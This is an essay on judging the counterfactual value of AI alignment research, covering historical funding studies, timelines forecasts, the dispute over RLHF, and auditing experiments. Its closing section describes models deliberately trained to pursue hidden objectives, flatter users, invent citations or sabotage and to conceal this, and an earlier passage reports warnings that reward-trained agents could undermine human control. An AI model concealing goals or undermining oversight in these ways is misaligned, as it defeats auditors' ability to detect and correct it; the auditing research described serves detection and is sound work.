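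Hindsight's teams looked for what a new missile had that the old one lacked. Both missiles depended on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, so the teams didn't count that science. The TRACES researchers chose technologies that were new in themselves, which let them count the old science too. Hindsight therefore came closer to measuring what recent research added, while TRACES came closer to measuring everything an innovation depended on.

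The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight's "undirected" research was mostly small projects by one or two investigators, outside any larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. In TRACES, a separate team for each innovation decided what counted as non-mission research. The first demonstration of a new concept could therefore count as non-mission research in one study and technology in the other.

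Counting events also gives the transistor no more weight than a minor improvement to a component. Hindsight's final report identified four groups of scientific work that many of the weapons relied on: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced. The report also warned readers not to judge fundamental science by its figures, since someone who didn't know wave mechanics was unlikely to have invented the transistor. In the same years the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, recommended that the department increase its spending on basic research by 8 to 10% a year.

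Hindsight also had the more ambitious aim of calculating the return on research spending, but this was never achieved. Over 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon, so any index would have to divide the cost of each piece of research among its uses. The advances in a single weapon also worked in combination, and nobody could say how much of the improvement each one had caused. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty dividing the credit for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 finding. The Department of Defense had this difficulty even though it had chosen cases where it knew the research had been used.

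Both studies started from technologies that worked, so they can't show what fraction of undirected projects led to anything, and a funder needs that fraction to choose between agendas. Leaving out failures also weakens one of Hindsight's findings. Hindsight examined a sample of important scientific contributions that had not come from the recognised experts of the time. In each case the researcher had disagreed with colleagues about the merit of an approach, left the group and found new money. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several independent funders. That seems reasonable, but the sample excludes researchers who left, found new money and turned out to be wrong.

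A study like Hindsight that listed what is new in the safeguards of the latest AI models would probably credit almost everything to recent experiments and tests. A study like TRACES would follow the same safeguards back through decades of work in statistics and decision theory. Both accounts could be accurate, but a funder could not work out from either what another year of theory would add.

### Whether reviewers can predict which projects will succeed

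Funders can't wait decades to trace what research led to, so they ask reviewers to predict its value. The largest body of evidence on how well this works comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its panels score each grant application, and the agency converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 as the best. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores consistently produced more publications and citations.

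Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because many of the others had scores worse than the 40th percentile and would have no chance of funding now. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was paired with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

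The two results are compatible because reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones but are poor at ranking the strong ones. Two smaller studies, of about 400 and 1,492 grants, had found no correlation between scores and output among funded grants. *Research Funding*, an essay arguing for a modified lottery, takes this as a powerful case against the way the NIH sets priorities. In such a lottery, reviewers would only identify the sound applications, and the grants would be awarded among them at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards some of its grants this way.

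The 1% figure understates how much the score could matter to a funder that makes thousands of grants. Each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so a ten-point difference corresponded to about 96 citations, while the median grant earned about 128. Individual grants vary so much that the score is almost useless for judging any one of them, but the average difference could add up over many grants. Some of that difference may be spurious. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became harder to get and successful applications needed better scores. Later grants would then have had both better scores and more citations, even if reviewers couldn't predict which grants would do well.

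AI safety funders make far fewer grants than the NIH, so their mistakes have less chance to average out. They also have to decide whether one line of research deserves more money than another, which none of these studies asked a panel to judge. The NIH data show only how well reviewers rank medical research proposals.

A larger problem for the claim that some agendas are over-rewarded is that these studies use citations as their outcome. Citations are a form of recognition, so they are part of an agenda's reward as well as a sign of its value. Suppose reviewers prefer crowded subjects, and papers on those subjects attract more citations simply because more people are writing papers that could cite them. Reviewers' scores would then predict citations well even if work on crowded subjects did no more good than work on uncrowded ones. The effect could be large in alignment. Going by Arb Research's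 counts, a paper on sparse coding has about seven times as many chances of being cited by a close colleague as a paper in the learning-theoretic agenda.

### Papers recognised decades late

Citations can also arrive very late. Eugene Garfield, who owned the Science Citation Index, was the first to use citation data to study papers that scientists initially ignored but later valued. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), Garfield's work on delayed recognition was slow to gain recognition. The subject became prominent again in 2004, when Anthony van Raan named such papers "sleeping beauties".

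In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan measures how long a paper sleeps, how many citations a year it gets during that time, and how many it gets in the four years after it wakes. He reports that for papers in a deep sleep, meaning they get hardly any citations, the chance of waking declines as a power of the length of the sleep. If the power were 2, for instance, a paper that had slept for 20 years would be a quarter as likely to wake as one that had slept for ten. The length of the sleep mattered less for papers that were cited occasionally. This fits the idea that a neglected agenda is easier to revive if a few people keep working on it, although the occasionally cited papers may have been better to begin with.

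*Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) found that the most extreme cases of late recognition often became important in a different discipline from the one that published them. It also notes that existing models of how citations accumulate cannot predict late recognition. Specialists in the original discipline are therefore badly placed to spot such papers. Alignment theory could also be recognized late, for example if engineers meet a problem in a new type of AI system and find that a theorist had already solved it. But for years beforehand, the theorist's result may look identical to a useless one.

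Some researchers have looked for a measure that tracks practical use more closely than citations in other papers do. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) checks whether patents cite papers that went largely unnoticed for years, and whether inventors notice them before other scientists do. The nearest equivalent in alignment is an AI company or other developer adopting a method. A patent or an adopted method is better evidence of value than a citation in another paper, although some patented inventions never help anyone.

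These studies look only at papers that were eventually recognized after long neglect. They show that researchers can overlook good work for decades, but they can't show how common good work is among papers that are still neglected.

### How much time research has

Whether a delay of nine or 20 years matters depends on when the decisive choices about AI will be made, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

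The forecasters' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median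 year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

Part of the difference comes from the milestones, since an AI system could replace AI researchers before it can replace every lawyer and accountant. The panel also answered about six months before METR made its estimate. But its members have tended to underestimate AI progress. The institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that domain experts and superforecasters did so on three well-known benchmarks. Experts had also put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and this happened in 2026.

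The short forecasts have been unstable. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had pushed his prediction back to around 2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Less than three months later, they brought their timelines forward sharply. A researcher who planned a three-year project in January would have expected to finish before the forecast date, but by November would have expected to miss it.

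By Hindsight's figures, directed basic research started at the end of 2026 would take nine years to prove useful, until 2035, and undirected research would take 20 years, until 2046. If the decisive choices come in 2027, new work of either kind would arrive too late. That deadline counts against a long-term interpretability programme as much as against theory. It favours methods that already work and projects that take months, whichever agenda they belong to.

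A funder who is unsure can combine the forecasts. The panel's median answers imply roughly an 80% chance that general intelligence will not have arrived by 2039 (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) and a 60% chance for 2050 (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). If the funder gives half their credence to these figures and half to a deadline in 2027, a programme that needs until 2039 has a 40% chance of finishing in time. One that needs until 2050 has a 30% chance, which is about the level at which the pilot study in the earlier example stopped being worth its cost. A slow programme can therefore still be worth funding despite a serious chance of very short timelines, but its value then depends heavily on every other estimate.

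### Whether AI shortens the delay

All of this assumes that research takes as long as it did in the 1960s. The strongest evidence that some of it no longer does comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. An alignment theorist with a precise conjecture can now hope to learn quickly whether it is true.

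A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis states, whereas much of the difficulty in alignment theory is deciding what to prove. For example, a computer could check a proof that Thornley's agent would not give anything up to prevent its own shutdown, but researchers would still have to find out whether training can produce a model with the preferences the proof assumes, and whether the model would keep them in unfamiliar situations.

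The benefit of faster proofs depends on how much of the delay comes from proving. Suppose a theoretical idea takes 20 years to reach use: six to prove the results, six to learn whether the definitions fit real systems and eight for developers to adopt it. If AI reduced the proving time to almost nothing, the idea would still take 14 years. Project Hindsight found that scientific results reached engineers largely through personal contact, and that the engineers had to know the work existed. AI could speed up the other stages too, and adoption may be quicker because AI companies release new products far more often than the armed forces bought missiles in 1960. But the evidence from 2026 that AI speeds up the work is much stronger for proving than for the other stages.

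If AI speeds up AI development as well as safety research, the deadline also comes closer. Suppose a safety project needs eight years and the decisive choices are six years away. If AI doubles the speed of both the project and AI development, the project needs four years but has only three. It can finish in time only if AI speeds up the project more than it speeds up development. If AI made the project four times as fast and still doubled the speed of development, the project would take two years and finish a year early.

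The agendas that gain most from AI labour are those it speeds up more than it speeds up AI development. Theory could be one of them, because AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics, but only for theorists who already have good definitions. Interpretability and evaluations involve a lot of programming, which AI also does well, but their experiments use computing power that developers want for other purposes. It would help to know what limits the speed of research inside AI companies. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR studied this at Anthropic, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

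### Discounting work that AI could do later

If AI systems will soon do research well, a person who does the same research now may only bring the result forward. This is the problem of replaceability again, with an AI system in place of the second team. Let V be the value of a result if nobody else would ever find it, q the chance that AI would otherwise deliver it in time, and E the benefit of having it earlier in that case. The counterfactual value of doing the work now is

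(1 − q)V + qE

People have argued against research on how to prevent futures with extreme suffering on the grounds that aligned AI systems could do it later. But OpenAI and Anthropic plan to hand much of alignment research to AI as well, so it would be inconsistent for alignment researchers to discount other people's work for this reason but not their own. Within alignment, it would be just as inconsistent to say that theory can wait for AI mathematicians without asking how much interpretability and evaluation work can wait for AI programmers.

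The invented figures below show what an uneven discount can do. They leave out any benefit from having a result earlier.

| Agenda (invented values) | Value before discount | Chance that AI would do the work in time | Value if only theory is discounted | Value if all are discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 0.45 | **8** | 4.4 |
| Evaluations | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Theory | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | **5** |

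Theory ranks last if the discount applies only to it, and first if the discount applies to every agenda. Treating the agendas alike means estimating q for each one, and the estimates can differ. For example, an AI system built in 2028 can't test a model before its release in 2027, so q should be very low for some evaluation work. If q for evaluations were 0.1, they would be worth 5.4 and would rank first. Nobody has measured these chances for any of the three agendas.

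People can also set q too high by considering only whether AI will be capable of the work. Its developers must also be able to trust the results, and someone must ask for them early enough. If the chance that AI is capable is 90%, the chance that developers can trust the results given that is 60%, and the chance that someone asks in time given both is 70%, then q is about 0.38. Research that helps people decide whether to trust an AI that does research deserves a smaller discount, because they can't rely on that AI's own assurances. Interpretability researchers, evaluators and theorists can all argue that some of their work does this.

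The discount also depends on timelines. If AI can do the research in 2027, it will overtake most slow projects before they finish. If it can't do so until 2050, a result that people reach in 2035 will have been in use for 15 years before AI could replace it. Slow research by humans gets most of its value from the possibility that AI takes longer than the AI Futures Project expects. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback if things take longer. A funder who followed this advice would pay mainly for work that could help within a year, and would keep some slower projects going in each agenda in case AI takes longer.

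## A case history: the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an alignment technique that has been in wide use for years. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it and applied it to language models between 2017 and 2020. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, and its main competitors adopted it too. People who worked on these systems still disagree about whether RLHF made a catastrophe less likely or more likely, even though this is a case where hindsight should reveal the counterfactual value of alignment research if it ever can.

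RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. People compare the model's answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the scores predict people's choices by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. People may write these themselves or choose them from the model's own output.

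### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He never expected the technique to be enough, because people often can't tell whether an AI system's action will turn out well, and a system might behave until it is able to do serious harm. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate and iterated amplification, in which people use AI help to handle questions too hard for them alone. Like RLHF, these remedies train models on expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. Work on RLHF would show that it could be done, let researchers see which of the predicted failures actually happened, and give them practice at turning theory into working systems.

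Most of these benefits depend on timing, because the early work was meant to let later steps start sooner. Christiano planned to build a first prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018, and he says his schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In the discussion under his post, he said the most compelling argument against his impact was that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seemed to start working only later. He had misjudged the size of model that debate would need by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suit small models. If that is right, RLHF was over-rewarded relative to those approaches, at least as a use of his own time.

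The main objection to RLHF was that making AI systems more useful also makes them more profitable, which attracts money and speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more commercially important, it became more certain that others would develop it anyway. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

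### The $10 billion estimate

Christiano published his defence on the forum LessWrong eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

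Christiano objected that if every influence on AI investment were this large, the influences would add up to far more than the total variation. Habryka then explained his calculation. He guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, that such totals varied by about 50% from year to year, and that products like ChatGPT accounted for about half of that variation. Products would then account for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that.

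Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5% in the total. He also withdrew part of his objection, because only the variances of independent influences have to add up to the total variance, and the effects themselves can sum to much more. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

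If AI progress were proportional to spending, one year with 2–5% more money would bring later milestones forward by 1 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano guessed that a single year's increase would bring them forward by less than a week, and a longer-lasting rise in total investment by one to two weeks. The size of the effect would depend on diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people, among other things. Overall, he estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

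Habryka thought that a good part of the extra money would aim directly at general AI, and that this made it three to five times as harmful as other AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more, and his final estimate was 8–16 weeks.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
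|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | At least half | Little, because supervised training would have had a very similar effect |
| Whether others would have developed RLHF | Doubtful without the safety researchers | Yes, when it mattered commercially |

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of ChatGPT's effect differed by a factor of about five, but the gap is much wider for RLHF. If RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect and nobody else would have developed it, Habryka's figures imply four to eight weeks. Christiano didn't put numbers on the last two rows, but if RLHF accounted for a fifth of the effect and half of that would have happened anyway, his one to four weeks shrink to between 0.7 and 2.8 days. The two estimates then differ by a factor of more than 20. Most of the disagreement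 is therefore about supervised training and who else would have done the work, so better investment figures would do little to resolve it.

The same is true of figures on ChatGPT's popularity. When analysts reported that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. That was reasonable evidence about ChatGPT, but it didn't show whether people came for the effects of RLHF or for a free chatbot that was easy to use. Christiano thought the convenient interface mattered more, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4.

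### Whether supervised training would have served as well

Two models that OpenAI offered to software developers allow a rough comparison. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested 003 was a real but modest improvement over 002. A commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed that the big improvement came with 002. Another commenter found 002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was qualitatively better on the day it came out.

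The models may also have differed in their training data, which could account for some of the difference between them. The comparison leaves out part of what RLHF research might have contributed, because the supervised model learned from human ratings too. If the earlier research encouraged OpenAI to collect those ratings, both models benefited from it, and comparing them shows only what the reinforcement learning added.

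In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, was sometimes hostile to users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney showed what companies would have had to sell without the technique, and he called it "economically unviable". One reply was that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, did not. With only one product to look at, and only guesses about how it was trained, observers couldn't tell whether its faults came from a weak method or poor execution.

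Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good answers only slightly but prevent many of its bad ones. Companies worry about the worst answers when they decide whether to release a product. If so, a modest difference in average quality could have a large commercial effect, and Christiano's comparisons and Habryka's reading of Sydney could both be right.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities. To show that RLHF mattered, he cites InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI trained with RLHF before ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo thinks this makes Christiano's claim about supervised training very suspect.

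How much the result proves depends on what training the larger model had. The sentence Ngo quotes from OpenAI mentions only "a 175B GPT-3 model", but he infers from a figure in the paper that it had supervised fine-tuning. If it had no fine-tuning, the comparison shows that RLHF is much better than none, which Christiano never denied. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also objected that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the raters who were judging it. Ngo first thought this made little difference, but when a commenter pressed him, he conceded that it could bring the factor of 100 "a long way down". He still faults Christiano for not discussing such a striking result.

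Even a flawless version of the InstructGPT experiment would measure only how much people like the answers. It wouldn't show when another company would have found the same method, or how much investment the better answers attracted.

### Who else would have done it

Christiano believed that a team under John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist at OpenAI, had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good" without the earlier work. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. He also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities, except Anthropic, had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

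Ngo's history adds evidence for Habryka's view. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several alignment researchers joined the project. DeepMind's equivalent was Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF under Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." If the head of a leading lab expected the method to fail, it was probably less obvious to others than Christiano supposed.

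Researchers who said they were motivated by alignment did this work at all three companies. Many of them could have argued that someone else would do it anyway, and each might have been right, as with the two interchangeable interpretability teams in the Sonnet 4.5 example. Suppose that each company's team was six months behind the next. The method would then have arrived six months late without the leading team, but the world might have waited another three years without all three, until a team with no connection to alignment developed it.

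Each figure correctly answers a different question. A funder considering one more grant needs the effect of a single team, while someone asking whether the alignment field sped up AI needs the effect of all three. Much of the dispute between Christiano and his critics comes from switching between the two figures. Neither figure is known, because nobody has shown when an unconnected team would have started.

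### The charge of rationalisation

Ngo objects mainly to the reasoning, and doesn't say he is confident that the acceleration did harm. People can imagine many answers to the question of what would have happened without a piece of work, so a researcher who wants a well-paid job at a famous company can usually find one in which taking the job makes the world safer. Ngo includes himself, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He notes that Christiano's defence originally did not mention ChatGPT. When someone appeals to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate, Ngo wants the field to assume they are rationalising unless they have shown a lot of integrity, for instance by publicly criticising an employer.

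Motives matter in this dispute because almost every number in it is a participant's guess. They affect how far to trust someone's estimate of what RLHF did, how much sooner it arrived or who else would have built it, but they aren't evidence about those questions themselves. Habryka had a stake too, since by his own account he had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to commercial use. One commenter told Ngo that he might be following incentives as well, since his criticisms had won him status and upvotes.

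Motives are also hard to infer from the outside. Ngo wrote that Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's early language-model research and now runs Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim. Commenters also told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about alignment and a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, had praised an early RLHF paper for measuring how the method breaks down under too much optimisation. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

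Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing capable AI systems, wrote the most detailed reply from someone whose work Ngo's essay criticises. He agreed that he was following the same policy as Christiano, and that he should abandon it if it had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero. According to Marks, today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, they reason in text people can read, and they can help with research whose results are hard to check. He thinks safety research and the choice to build on language models deserve some of the credit. He also defended starting with RLHF as good science, because if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they couldn't have known whether the debate had helped or just the human ratings.

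Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck, and that checking this would require counterfactuals he doesn't trust anyone to evaluate. But his view that the field was lucky itself depends on such a counterfactual. If participants can't evaluate counterfactuals reliably, they should be less certain both that the work helped and that it did harm, and they shouldn't assume harm. Another commenter preferred a community in which people try honestly to weigh such effects, even if they rationalise somewhat, to one that forbids the attempt.

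Some errors would remain even if everyone were honest. Marks pointed out that the results of acting are easier to observe than the results of not acting, so retrospective assessments favour people who acted. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gave the example of a retreat in early 2023 where his group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their reasoning. The group published none of these ideas and kept working on its theory of agents. Kulveit says that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken", and that his group had trouble getting funding and keeping staff until 2026. If withholding the ideas was valuable, the group was under-rewarded for it. But a funder would struggle to reward this, because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet about it.

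### Whether arriving sooner did harm

Suppose that RLHF arrived d years sooner because of the alignment researchers, and that each year brought benefits worth b and did harm worth h. The net effect is

d × (b − h)

If others would soon have done the same work, d is small, and so are the benefits and the harm. Replaceability therefore can't show whether the work was good or bad. One commenter accused people who defend speeding up AI of "accounting fraud", because they treat the good effects of their work as counterfactual and the bad effects as inevitable. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat only the bad effects as counterfactual.

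Christiano argued that speeding up AI could itself be beneficial. Without RLHF, he thought, people would underestimate what models can do, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt when they found out. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to being dangerous. Suppose that without RLHF, AI would take seven years to reach that stage and one more year to become uncontrollable, and that RLHF changes these periods to five years and two years. Researchers lose two early years and gain one late year. This helps if the late year is more useful for safety work than the two early ones, even though the danger arrives a year sooner.

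Later events have weakened this argument. Ngo observes that people used it to justify speeding up one input to AI after another, always assuming that something else would hold progress back later. Computing hardware was the strongest candidate, but AI investment then grew so fast that it made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Marks, who thinks most of Christiano's arguments have held up, considers this one bad or half-baked in retrospect. A commenter defended it by arguing that self-improving AI systems would still improve more slowly if they started with fewer chips. Another replied that self-improvement now seems likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware spending, which would make the earlier acceleration about as badly timed as possible. Still, nobody can observe how abrupt progress would have been if companies had discovered chatbots three years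 later.

Christiano has become more worried about the path AI is on. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, from September 2026, he warned that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He was writing about reinforcement learning in general and did not reassess his earlier work. Someone who thinks language models would have reached this point without RLHF can accept his figures and still believe that RLHF helped.

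Better evidence could settle parts of the dispute. A company could train one copy of a base model with RLHF and another with the best supervised method, then have hostile users test both. Internal records might show when teams outside the alignment community first planned to use human feedback. These facts would narrow the estimates of what the technique added and how much sooner it arrived. They wouldn't show whether b is larger than h, which depends on how a year of safety research in 2018 compares with a year just before AI becomes dangerous. It is now clear how widely companies adopted RLHF, but not whether the world is safer because alignment researchers developed it first.

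## Controlled tests that set interpretability against other methods

Researchers can test a tool's value by searching for a flaw in a model with and without it. They train a model to have a known flaw, give different tools to people or AI agents who don't know what the flaw is, and count how many find it. The difference in success rate measures the tool's counterfactual value on a small scale, whereas nobody can rerun the years before ChatGPT without RLHF to see what difference it made. Many of the rival tools only let their users question the model from outside, as evaluators do, so these tests compare interpretability with evaluations fairly directly.

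### The auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known contest of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all the reward models used in RLHF. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover that the model was doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

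The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only send the model questions. This is weak evidence that access to internals helped, because even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the single failure would fall on the fourth team. The successful teams also had both kinds of access, so the result can't separate the value of interpretability from the value of the training data.

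People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas and won 13% of the time. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most for winning.

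The interpretability tool in that study was a sparse autoencoder. Agents succeeded when the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the target's training data, including the invented documents, and failed when its training text left those documents out. The tool may have been little more than a complicated way to search the incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried a newer tool on the same hidden objective. One network turns an activation h into a text description z, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the squared error between the original and the reconstruction ĥ:

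‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

A good description has to carry information from the activation, although it may also contain false details. Agents that could only chat with the model and read these descriptions found the root cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on similarly general text didn't help.

How much the descriptions helped depended on what else the agents had. When agents could search only the documents from the target's pre-training, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there. The results of such a test therefore depend on the user's habits as well as the tool.

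### Internal tools against questioning

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of flaws. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent chats with a model, sometimes using one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

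With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools did not use the model's internals. They had the model continue a piece of raw text (58.0%), write the user's next message (53.2%) or finish an answer that the agent had begun (51.6%). A helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the three techniques did no better than chat.

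Results for the five internal tools depended on how the researchers trained the target model. Some targets learned their behaviour from documents that described it and others from sample conversations, and the researchers used either a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to confess. For document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for conversation-trained models, and against the stronger secrecy training they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. One tool, which steered the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

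These averages combine very different results for individual flaws. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped with this flaw, but getting the model to write the user's next message revealed it in 15 of 16 runs. A ranking of tools by average score can therefore depend on which flaws are tested.

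*AuditBench* also doesn't penalise false alarms, since nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so the test was easier in that respect.

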